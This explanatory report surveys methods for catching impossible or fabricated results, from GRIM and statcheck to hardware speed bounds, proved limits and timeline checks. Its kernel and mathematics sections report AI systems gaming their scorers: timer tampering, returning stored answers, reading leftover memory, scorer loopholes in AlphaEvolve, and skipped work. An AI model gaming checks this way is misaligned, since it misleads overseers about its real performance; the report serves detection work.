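In the Kool-Aid example the reported SD was 1.34. Suppose the fabricator learns that a mean of 5.19 is impossible and changes it to 5.18, so that S = 145 and S²/N is 750.89. An SD printed as 1.34 lies between 1.335 and 1.345, so (N − 1)SD² lies between 48.12 and 48.84. The new mean passes GRIM, but with this SD it fails GRIMMER, because the sum of squares would have to be a whole number between 799.01 and 799.74, and there is none.

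The sum of the answers and the sum of their squares must also be both odd or both even, because an odd number has an odd square and an even number has an even square. If the fabricator had changed the mean to 5.21 instead, S would be 146 and the sum of squares would lie between 809.41 and 810.13. The only whole number in that range is 810, which is even like 146, so the pair passes.

For 28 people and an SD near 1.34, the interval for the sum of squares is about 0.72 wide, and the whole numbers that sum could equal are 2 apart. An invented SD therefore has about a 36% chance of passing. Combined with the 28% chance for the mean, an invented pair passes about 10% of the time. The interval widens as the group or the SD grows, which is why Anaya found the test strongest when both are small. GRIMMER's result also depends on the SD formula. Some software divides by N instead of N − 1, which makes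 a mean of 5.18 and an SD of 1.34 compatible.

SPRITE (Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques) tries to build a set of answers that would produce the reported summary. It needs the mean, the SD, the number of people, and the lowest and highest possible answers. It starts with any set of answers that has the right mean, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, changing the spread but not the mean, until the SD matches. For 28 answers with a mean of 5.21 and an SD of 1.34, one solution is five 3s, two 4s, eight 5s, eight 6s and five 7s.

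Some summaries are impossible only because of the limits of the scale. Crone and Green give the example of 25 people who rated their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The nearest possible means are 6.96 and 7.00. If answers can be any whole number, an SD of 0.79 is compatible with a mean of 6.96. But on a scale that ends at 7, a mean of 6.96 requires twenty-four 7s and one 6, so the SD must be 0.20.

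SPRITE's search may miss a solution, so failing to find one does not quite prove that the summary is impossible. A newer algorithm called CLOSURE reconstructs every dataset that could have led to the summary, according to *Reconstruct Raw Data from Summary Statistics* (2025), the manual for an R package. If CLOSURE finds none, the summary is impossible.

### Recomputing p-values

Many studies also report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. The p-value follows from two other reported numbers: a test statistic, such as t, and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. A program called statcheck exploits this. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four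 steps:

1. Convert the article to plain text.
2. Find results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001".
3. Recalculate p from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. Compare it with the reported p, and mark the result as a gross inconsistency if the difference changes whether it is significant.

Statcheck allows for rounding when it compares reported and recalculated p-values. In "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", the printed 2.0 could stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Statcheck accepts the result because part of that range is below .05, even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055.

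Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the articles with readable results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. In a smaller sample, the program read only 67.5% of the results found by hand, mostly because it skips tables and non-standard formats. It also flags some correct results as inconsistent because it ignores adjustments to p-values for multiple tests.

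This makes statcheck less certain than GRIM on suitable data. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which the program caught more than 83% of errors and accepted more than 96% of correct results. If 100 of 2,000 p-values were wrong, a program with exactly those rates would flag 83 wrong values and 76 correct ones.

| Test | What it needs | Constraint |
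|---|---|---|
| GRIM | mean, number of people, number of questions | the answers have a whole-number sum |
| GRIMMER | the same, plus the SD | the squares also have a whole-number sum, odd or even to match |
| SPRITE | mean, SD, number of people, ends of the scale | some set of answers produces the summary |
| statcheck | test statistic, degrees of freedom, p-value | the p-value follows from the other two |

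A result that passes one test and fails another can be informative. In the Kool-Aid experiment, a control group of 27 people had a mean of 3.87, which is also impossible, and the comparison of the two groups gave t(53) = 3.56, p < .001. This result passes statcheck, and calculating t from the two impossible means gives exactly 3.56. A typing error in the means would normally prevent such a match, because statistical software calculates t from the data, not from the printed means. Brown and Heathers therefore argue that an exact match with impossible means can be a strong indication that the test statistic is fictitious and came from an online calculator, but the match is still only a warning sign.

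### Invented data with correct statistics

Invented raw data with a correctly calculated summary will pass all of these tests, as the revised drug trial does. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) state this limit for GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. For example, SPRITE can build a set of 28 answers for the Kool-Aid experiment that nobody gave but that have the correct mean and SD. It can supply raw data in the same way for any invented summary that is arithmetically possible.

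How easily a language model's numbers pass the tests depends on how the model produces them. When it writes a table directly, it chooses the figures one after another, and nothing in that process ensures that a mean is possible for its group size. The model may work out a suitable total first, but it can also write a mean that only looks plausible, which GRIM has a good chance of catching if the groups are small.

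When a model writes code that generates the data, the statistics calculated from that data are arithmetically consistent. A few lines of code can draw 28 random whole numbers from 1 to 7 and calculate their mean and SD. Both figures come from the same list, so they always satisfy GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE, and a p-value calculated from the list will match its test statistic. Models have been able to do this for years. *Evaluating the Feasibility of ChatGPT in Healthcare* describes how ChatGPT supplied code in several programming languages to create patient data with a chosen death rate. Such data may still look odd in ways that break no rule of arithmetic. For example, a trial dataset made with ChatGPT had no missing values (*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*).

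There is little direct evidence on how often statistics written by models fail these tests. The closest measurement comes from *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026), which found that differences and percentage changes were less consistent in fabricated tables than in human-written ones. This supports the idea that models are prone to arithmetic errors when they write tables directly.

Agents that run real experiments make another kind of error, in which the code calculates a number correctly but the report mislabels it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

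GRIM can catch a mean taken from the wrong run only if the sample size reported with it comes from a different run. For example, if an agent takes a mean of 5.18 from a run with 28 cases and reports it for a run with 30, the mean fails, because 155/30 rounds to 5.17 and 156/30 is 5.20. If the agent also copies the 28, the mean passes. Many machine-learning experiments use thousands of test cases, and at that size a percentage with one decimal place always passes.

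## Physical and mathematical limits

A running time in a report often has no total or average to check it against. A checker can still reject it if it is physically impossible, just as a reader can dismiss a ten-minute marathon without having seen the race. Such limits come from outside the output, so someone has to work them out beforehand.

The most developed example concerns kernels, which are programs for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so several research groups now have language models write kernels and score the results by speed. A chip can do only so many calculations and fetch only so many bytes per second, which sets a minimum running time for any task.

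### The speed-of-light bound

Engineers call this minimum time the speed of light, by analogy with physics. It depends on how long the arithmetic and the data transfer take. The arithmetic takes at least the number of operations divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The data transfer takes at least the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its main memory.

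A GPU can calculate with some numbers while it fetches others, so the two times may overlap and a checker shouldn't add them. The program still can't finish before the slower of the two, so the bound is the larger one:

T = max(operations / arithmetic rate, bytes / bandwidth).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used test of AI-written kernels, gives a worked example. The task is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number.

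1. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations.
2. The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, so it moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB.
3. The H100's peak rate is about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds (ms).
4. Its memory bandwidth is about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the transfer takes at least 0.03 ms.
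5. The larger of the two is 0.138 ms, and any shorter time is impossible for a program that does this work.

The calculation assumes that the arithmetic units are never idle, that the program starts instantly and that each number crosses main memory only once. Real programs don't meet these conditions, so they usually take longer than the bound. The lab therefore treats even a time very close to the bound as a reason to investigate further.

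The bound works even when no one knows how a false time was obtained. This is useful because models kept finding new ways to fool the benchmark after the lab blocked the old ones. Some kernels did nothing, but the evaluator accepted them because it read a correct answer that the reference program had left in memory.

The bound is useless for very small tasks. The bound for multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices on an H100 is about 0.0001 ms, but starting a kernel takes longer than that. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.002 ms for a kernel with almost nothing to do on a newer Nvidia chip. A kernel that does no work would therefore pass the check easily. Many of the original KernelBench tasks ran in microseconds, and the lab enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 ms so that start-up time wouldn't hide real differences in speed. Larger tasks also make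 the bound more useful.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels automatically. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard library for AI programming, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs. The system kept the kernels whose output matched PyTorch's and asked the models for faster versions. On 250 KernelBench tasks, it produced 186 kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. But the company's most prominent claim was that its kernels for common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's.

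Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. According to Clark in *Import AI 401*, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noted that the system had found a way to avoid the correctness test. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the statement Sakana AI issued within four days of the announcement. In it, Sakana AI apologised and confirmed that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code and could find other exploits in the tasks. The company had already discarded some early results because kernels were reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run. Its chief executive, David Ha, then put the likely gains at 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

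Reviewers can check claims like these against a hardware bound before reading the code, because the largest possible speedup is the reference program's time divided by the bound. Suppose PyTorch took 0.20 ms for the large matrix multiplication above (the figure is invented). No kernel that did the same work could be more than 1.45 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would require a time of 0.002 ms, about one-seventieth of the bound.

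A huge speedup is sometimes possible, though. One of the announced kernels, for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, was about 57 times as fast as PyTorch. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other matrix. At the size in the example, rescaling takes 17 million multiplications, while general matrix multiplication takes 137 billion operations. If the reference program uses the general method, a legitimate replacement can be dozens of times faster.

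By September 2025 the company had revised its paper. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that exploited the loopholes had passed the benchmark's tests with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

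### A bound for every task

Nvidia has since built a benchmark around the speed-of-light bound. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and calculated a bound for each test case with a program called SOLAR. It works in three stages:

1. It runs the reference program and records each operation, along with the shapes of the arrays that go in and come out.
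2. It rewrites each operation in a standard mathematical notation that makes the amount of work explicit. A language model writes the conversion for any operation that SOLAR hasn't met before, and SOLAR tests the result against the original.
3. It adds up the operations and bytes and applies the formula above. It assumes that an ideal kernel would combine the steps and keep intermediate results on the chip, so it doesn't count trips to main memory for those.

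In one example, a kernel multiplies two arrays and adds a third. It has to move about 126 MB, which takes 0.016 ms on Nvidia's B200 chip at 8 trillion bytes per second. SOLAR puts the lower bound on the kernel's runtime at 0.06 ms, so the limit comes from the arithmetic rather than from moving data.

If a kernel's time is below the bound, the benchmark's rule is to review both the kernel and the bound. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) adopted a similar rule in *CANN Bench* for 1,060 test cases on a Huawei chip. They state that no real program can beat their bound, but list three explanations for a time that does: a bound that is too high, an exploit, or a gap in their model of the chip.

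The review matters more because CANN Bench doesn't cap its scores. A kernel scores 0.5 for matching a baseline program and 1 for reaching the bound, but a time below the bound can score more than 1. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a bound of 50, a false time of 10 would score 5.

During tests of SOL-ExecBench, AI agents submitted about 4,000 kernels, and Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of them (14.5%) for exploits. They found these through checks while the kernels ran and through a language model that read the code. These were the most common types:

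| Exploit | Kernels rejected | Why the time may stay above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task required | 259 | The kernel really does the work, only less exactly |
| Tampering with the timer | 134 | The false time can be any value, including a plausible one |
| Doing work where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | The kernel may hide only part of the work |
| Returning stored results | 67 | Copying the results also takes time |

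Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the 589 had times below the bound and would therefore have been caught by it alone. The share could be small, since nearly half of the rejected kernels used lower precision, typically calculating with 16-bit numbers where the task required 32-bit ones and then converting the results back. Chips do 16-bit arithmetic faster, but such a kernel still has to read and write 32-bit data, so lower precision won't take it below the bound if data transfer sets the limit.

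Whether the check catches a kernel that copies a stored answer depends on the task. In the matrix multiplication on the H100, copying the answer means reading 32 MB and writing 32 MB, which takes at least 0.02 ms. That can be far below the bound of 0.138 ms, so the check could catch it. But if the task is only to replace the negative numbers in one such matrix with zeros, a kernel that does the computation also has to read 32 MB and write 32 MB. The bound is then 0.02 ms too, so a kernel that copies a stored answer from main memory always passes.

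The bound exposes a false speedup only if the speedup is larger than the ratio of the kernel's true time to the bound. If a kernel takes four times as long as the bound, its reported time can be half its true time and still pass. Most kernels are slow enough for this to happen. SOL-ExecBench gives a score of 0.5 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching the bound. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the bound. If the baseline took ten times as long as the bound, a kernel with the median score would take 4.3 times as long as the bound, and it would still pass if an exploit made it look four times as fast.

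### Bounds that are wrong

The check misses false times if the bound is too low and rejects true ones if it is too high. SOLAR can set the bound too high because it uses only the shapes of arrays, not their values. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss shortcuts that particular data allow. For the diagonal matrix, a bound calculated from shape alone would be 0.138 ms, the same as for any other matrix of that size. Rescaling the rows needs only about 0.02 ms on the same chip, so a legitimate kernel that took 0.03 ms would look impossible.

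Luo and colleagues describe a kernel whose speedup was genuine and came partly from the values in its input. The task was to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens from each sequence of text. A sequence with no more than 2,048 tokens needs no scoring, because all of its tokens are picked. Every sequence was that short in 69 of the 128 test cases, which helped the kernel achieve an overall speedup of 1,101 times over PyTorch. On another task, early runs also showed speedups of more than 1,000 times, but those were false because the kernels were returning stored answers. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether a speedup is genuine from its size alone, and they could wrongly reject the genuine one if they used a bound that included the unnecessary scoring.

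Sometimes a task needs no calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 KernelBench tasks for various faults, according to the Stanford lab. Some had answers that never changed. One pattern was to apply softmax, which turns a list of n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, and then take the mean, which is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading its input is always right, but it would break any bound calculated from the reference program's operations. Whether this counts as cheating depends on whether the task was to produce the answer or to carry out the steps.

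Even the standard example assumes a particular method, since its figure of 137 billion operations comes from the textbook way of multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to replace eight half-size multiplications with seven by doing some extra additions. Using his method once would reduce the multiplication time from 0.138 to about 0.121 ms, so a true result could in principle fall below the published bound if the additions took little enough time.

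The hardware figures can also be wrong for a particular run. Lin and colleagues fixed the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz, but Luo and colleagues recorded speeds of up to 1,950 MHz on the same type of chip. Arithmetic speed is proportional to clock speed, so an arithmetic bound calculated for 1,500 MHz would be 30% too high at 1,950 MHz.

Data left over from an earlier run can cause a similar problem. Princeton's *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light* puts the bandwidth of the H100's L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, at roughly 5 to 10 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.35 trillion for main memory. A kernel that reads its data from the cache can legitimately beat a bound based on main memory's bandwidth. SOL-ExecBench prevents this by clearing the cache before every timed run.

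Errors in the other direction are less harmful. A chip that slows down because of heat or power limits can't reach its specified peak, so the bound is lower than necessary and misses more false times. SOLAR can raise some bounds by accounting for how much data fits on the chip, since anything that doesn't fit may have to be fetched again. A higher bound catches more false times, but each refinement adds an assumption that could be wrong.

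### Proved limits in mathematics

Mathematical proofs can provide limits that don't depend on a chip's specifications. For example, Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1953 that, in three dimensions, at most 12 balls can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping one another. If a hypothetical AI search for such arrangements reported a score of 13, we would know that the scoring program was faulty without inspecting the arrangement.

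A likely fault is too large a tolerance for rounding errors. Thirteen balls of radius 1 can all touch a central ball of the same size if their centres may be as little as 1.913 apart instead of the required 2. A scorer that allowed a 5% shortfall would accept this arrangement.

AI searches can exploit faults in the checks on their output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In this system, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic scorer selects the best. During the tests, AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes instead of finding genuine solutions. For instance, some scorers were meant to ensure that a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at certain points.

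A proved limit can catch only the false results that cross it. One problem given to AlphaEvolve asks for a non-negative function that makes a certain ratio as small as possible. Before AlphaEvolve, the smallest ratio anyone had achieved was 1.50992, and mathematicians had proved that no function could get below 1.28. A reported ratio of 1.20 would therefore prove that the scorer was at fault, but a false ratio of 1.45 would break no known limit and would look like a new record.

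Where no one has proved a limit, an extraordinary score is only a warning sign, but it can still lead to the fault. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI-written programs arrange 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The paper reports that after 40 runs of each search method, one program scored about four times as high as any earlier result. That program had scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The scorer tested whether the listed transactions formed a valid order, but it didn't count them, which would have been enough to reject the schedule.

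Scorers for other computing tasks had similar gaps. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that one scorer accepted a server that answered only 2% of requests. In three of four tasks with such gaps, the faults were found only when someone reran the programs. Two geometry tasks, whose scorers properly checked the programs' output, had no such problems.

A score can also reach a proved limit without exceeding it and still be worthless. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes searches for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. For comparison, a conventional search without a language model scored codes only on how much information they could hold. It reached the theoretical maximum at every size tested, but none of those codes could correct even a single error. The search with a language model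 also scored error protection, but it used a fast estimate that was often too high. Checking against the limit on how much information a code can hold could not reveal either problem, and only an exact calculation showed that the estimates were wrong.

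## Dates and the order of events

Dates follow rules as strict as those of arithmetic, and most biographies, medical records and project reports contain enough dates to test. Some rules apply to a single date and others to a pair. A more general method can test any number of events together.

### Tests on one date

Some dates don't exist, such as 31 April or 29 February 2023, but invented dates are rarely among them. A day from 1 to 31 and a month from 1 to 12 can combine in 372 ways, and 365 of those are real dates in an ordinary year, so a random combination is a real date 98% of the time. Some clock times don't exist on certain days either. In New York, clocks jumped from 1:59 to 3:00 a.m. on 10 March 2024, so 2:30 a.m. did not occur there that day.

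A stated weekday gives a much stronger test, since a random one passes only one time in seven. A program can find the weekday of 14 March 2024, the start of the invented drug trial, by counting from a known date:

1. 1 January 2024 was a Monday.
2. 14 March came 30 + 29 + 14 = 73 days later.
3. Dividing 73 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, and three days after Monday is Thursday.

Anyone who forgets the leap day gets Wednesday.

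A document can't report the outcome of an event that happened after its author finished writing. If a summary dated 5 March gives the attendance at a conference held on 12 June of the same year, either the figure is invented or one of the dates is wrong. The rule applies only to events the text describes as past, because documents often mention plans. Cover dates also need some allowance, since many magazines appear before the date printed on them.

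### Tests on two dates

*An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) classifies errors in databases that store facts as networks. One of its examples of inconsistent values is a date of death earlier than the date of birth. A similar rule for hospital records is that patients cannot leave before they are admitted. Rules about order are easy to satisfy, because anyone inventing a life story would normally put the birth first.

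A stated age is harder to get right by accident. Someone born in 1952 who retired in 2011 was 58 or 59 at the time, depending on their birthday. If a fabricator picks a retirement age between 50 and 69 at random, two of the twenty choices pass. If the text gives both dates in full, only one passes. But a fabricator who subtracts the years will pass, and some true ages fail the check. Under the traditional Korean system, for example, a baby is one year old at birth and gains a year every New Year's Day.

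Many date rules have a weaker version that gives only a warning sign.

| Impossible | Unusual but possible |
|---|---|
| A clinic visit on "Sunday 14 March 2024" | A clinic visit on Sunday 17 March 2024 |
| A death before the birth | A death at the age of 115 |
| A discharge before the admission | A hospital stay of two years |
| A mother younger than her child | A woman who gives birth at 60 |

A detail that is only a warning sign on its own can be impossible given the information in the input. If the clinic's records show that it never opened on a Sunday during the trial, the visit on Sunday 17 March contradicts them.

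### Checking a whole timeline

A set of claims can be impossible even if every pair of them is possible. Suppose a model writes the following about an engineer (the example is invented):

> She joined the firm at least three years before her first patent. The patent came at least two years before she left. She left no more than four years after joining.

These three claims cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The first two imply at least five years between joining and leaving, and the third allows at most four.

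Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out a general method for finding such contradictions. They call the task the simple temporal problem. The checker writes every claim in one form, "event Y is at most w years after event X", or

Y − X ≤ w.

A claim with "at least" becomes a negative limit. If A came at least 3 years before B, then A's date minus B's date is at most −3 years. A claim with a minimum and a maximum becomes two limits. For a fixed date, the checker measures from an agreed starting point, such as 1 January 2000. If a claim gives only the order of two events, the limit can be zero, which allows both to fall on the same day.

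The checker then draws each event as a point and each claim as an arrow from X to Y, labelled w. A is joining the firm, B is the patent and C is leaving the firm.

| Claim | Limit | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A at least 3 years before B | A − B ≤ −3 | B → A, weight −3 |
| B at least 2 years before C | B − C ≤ −2 | C → B, weight −2 |
| C at most 4 years after A | C − A ≤ 4 | A → C, weight 4 |

Adding the weights along a path gives an upper limit on how long after the first event the last one can happen. The path A → C → B → A returns to its start with a total of 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so joining the firm would have to happen at least a year before itself. A closed path with a negative total is called a negative cycle, and it proves that no timeline fits the claims.

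Conversely, if there is no negative cycle, some timeline fits all the claims. One such timeline dates each event by the length of the shortest path to it from a starting point that has a path to every event. For any arrow of length w from X to Y, the shortest path to Y can't be longer than the shortest path to X plus w. Y is therefore dated at most w years after X, as the claim requires. If the engineer had left within five years instead of four, the cycle would sum to zero, and only one spacing would fit, with the patent in year 3 and the departure in year 5.

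The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds negative cycles by testing, for every pair of events, whether going through a third event gives a tighter limit on the time between them. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of events, so 50 events need about 125,000 steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. If the claims are consistent, the same calculation gives the earliest and latest possible date for each event.

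The method becomes much slower when claims contain alternatives. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John goes to work by car (30 to 40 minutes) or by bus (at least 60), and Fred goes by car (20 to 30 minutes) or in a carpool (40 to 50). John left home between 7:10 and 7:20 and arrived at work 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Fred got to work between 8:00 and 8:10. A checker can test the four combinations one at a time, and the only impossible one is John taking the bus and Fred the carpool. By bus, John arrives at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred leaves no earlier than 7:50 and the carpool arrives no earlier than 8:30. Twenty such choices would give over a million combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Most short texts contain few enough alternatives for a checker to try every combination.

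### Turning text into constraints

The algorithm is exact, but it needs numerical limits, and most texts give dates in words. A person, or more often a model, has to convert the words into numbers, and each conversion can introduce an error.

Many dates are vague, so the checker should treat "in 1991" as any time from 1 January to 31 December 1991. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2023) point out in *PaTeCon* that Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, gives 1991 as both the start and the end of Barack Obama's job at the law firm Sidley Austin. A program that took both entries as the same moment would conclude that the job lasted no time. Their program marks a comparison as "unknown" when the dates are too coarse to settle it.

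Other dates can be read in more than one way. For example, 03/04/2024 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (Sartori, Smet and Vanden Berghe, 2023) presents algorithms for problems in which each event has a list of possible time windows, which suits dates like this one. A developer can avoid the ambiguity in a model's own output by requiring the year-month-day format.

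Time zones can make a true sequence look reversed. If someone in Paris sends an e-mail at 9:00 and a colleague in New York replies at 3:30 the same morning, the reply came half an hour later, because New York is normally six hours behind. On the night when clocks go back, an hour repeats, so 1:10 can come after 1:50 even within one city.

Older documents may use a different calendar. The GDELT Project's *Knowledge Graphs Over Wikidata & Wikipedia* notes that the English Wikipedia gives the Abkhaz writer Dmitry Gulia's birth date as 9 February 1874, while Wikidata gives 21 February. Both are probably correct, because Russia used the Julian calendar until 1918, and in the 19th century it ran 12 days behind the Gregorian calendar. A Russian register that recorded the birth on "Saturday 9 February 1874" would be right, but a program using the modern calendar would calculate a Monday and reject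 it. In England the year began on 25 March until 1752, so a child born in December 1700 could have a baptism recorded the next month as January 1700.

Fiscal years cause similar confusion today. The US government's fiscal year 2025 began on 1 October 2024, so a contract signed in November 2024 belongs to fiscal 2025.

The program that extracts the dates can also attach them to the wrong event or person. For example, it might process "he died two years after the birth of his son in 1950" and record that the man was born in 1950 and died at the age of two. That timeline is possible, so no date rule would expose the mistake. If the same text says that the man married in 1945, the checker would wrongly report that the text has him marrying before he was born.

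### How often models produce impossible timelines

In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues measured how well models extract timelines. They wrote 360 stories and asked five models how each pair of events in a story related in time, such as whether one ended before the other began or the two overlapped. The models had to answer for each pair in both directions. One model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers. The table shows the results for the other four.

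| Model | Pairs where the two answers conflict | Complete timelines that are possible | Answers that match the human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 62.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 32.9% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 16.7% | 58.5% |

The stories presumably had possible timelines, so most of these contradictions came from the models misreading them. A checker using DeepSeek's timelines would have raised a false alarm for about one complete timeline in eight, and one using Qwen's would have rejected five in six. DeepSeek's timelines were also much more consistent than accurate, since about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

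The human annotators also produced impossible timelines, 32 out of 360, all because of the same error. They marked event A as ending exactly when event B began, B as ending exactly when event C began, and A as ending exactly when C began. Any two of these can be true together, but if the first two are true, A must end before C begins, because B takes some time.

Sakhawat and colleagues found that the models usually failed because they misread the order of events, and seldom because they combined correct facts badly. Flashbacks were the hardest case for the two best models. When both the story and the list of events put the later event first, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from above 90% to 74%. A checker may get better results in practice, because only 22 of the stories mentioned a year or a day of the month, and the models were cheap, with all the answers together costing about $9.

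Forcing the extracted timeline to be consistent doesn't solve the problem. Sakhawat and colleagues used a solver to find the consistent timeline closest to each model's answers, but this changed the accuracy of DeepSeek's answers by less than 0.1 points. *Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) builds a similar correction into its extraction method. A checker shouldn't correct timelines this way, because every corrected timeline passes, including one taken from an impossible text.

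Models also make mistakes when they calculate dates themselves. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on clock changes, time zones, week numbers and similar problems. On 500 questions written to sound natural, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%, while four open-weight models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. Some answers were wrong only in format, but the open-weight model Phi-4 got just 45.0% right even when the prompt spelled out the format and the model followed it every time. All seven models are small or old by current standards, and the questions concentrated on hard cases, so a current model's report should have a much lower error rate for ordinary dates.

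Simple tools can remove most of these errors. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test environment with three functions that add days to a date, count the days between two dates, and find the weekday of a given date.

### Date rules in Wikidata

Wikidata has more than 100 million entries, and its editors have written constraints for most kinds of fact, including dates. According to Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Diff within range*, a death should follow the birth by no more than 150 years. *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* (Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, 2024) shows how the same type of rule compares the dates of burial and death. Editors can list exceptions to a constraint, so an entry that violates one should be checked but isn't always wrong.

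Another rule, described in Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Contemporary*, requires that people linked as spouses, or as student and doctoral adviser, were alive at the same time. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikidata and its sister projects, suggests measuring how much such a rule can catch by drawing pairs of people at random and testing whether their recorded dates prove that they were never alive at the same time. It sets a target of proving this for more than 30% of pairs and estimates that the share can never reach 55%. If so, at least 45% of invented meetings between random people would pass. The share would probably be higher for meetings invented by a model, which is likely to choose two people from the same period.

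Chen and colleagues used a program to find date rules that usually hold in Wikidata. The program derived 644 rules from 27 million facts about people and organisations, recorded in January 2019, and these rules flagged 703,715 possible conflicts. For example, one entry listed the footballer Juli Fernández as playing for Andorra from 1998 to 2009 and also from 2002 onwards.

Many of the flags may be false alarms. Annotators graded a sample of 50 rules and judged 50% correct, 36% useful but with obvious exceptions, and 14% wrong. They often disagreed with one another. A rule learned from data gives only a warning sign until someone confirms that it has no exceptions.

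Rules written by people can be wrong too. Chen and colleagues took 12 rules from earlier research, mostly hand-written, and tested them on a sample of 50,000 facts. The rules flagged 107,104 combinations of facts as possible conflicts, and 103,662 of these came from a single rule, that nobody can belong to two sports teams at once. That rule is wrong because many athletes play for a club and a national team at the same time. A narrower rule, that nobody can play for two national football teams at once, avoids this mistake.

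## Contradictions within and between answers

Suppose the report on the invented drug trial states that "all 20 patients completed the trial" and, two pages later, that "two patients withdrew in the third week". These statements can't both be true, although neither breaks a rule of arithmetic or the calendar. A program can find contradictions between dates, like those in the engineer's career, by calculation. For most other statements, a person or a model has to judge whether two sentences conflict, and that judgement can be wrong even though it is certain that contradictory statements can't both be true.

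### Contradictions within one text

This check needs only the text, and has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims that each state one fact.
2. Pair the claims that concern the same thing, such as how many patients finished the trial.
3. Test each pair with a general language model or with an entailment model, which is a classifier that labels one sentence as implied by another, contradicted by it, or neither.

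The second step reduces the number of tests. A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair among 38 claims would take 703 tests. A checker that pairs claims too narrowly may miss the conflict in the drug trial, because one sentence mentions completing the trial and the other mentions withdrawing from it. Testing pairs also can't detect a contradiction that appears only when three claims are combined, like the one in the engineer's career.

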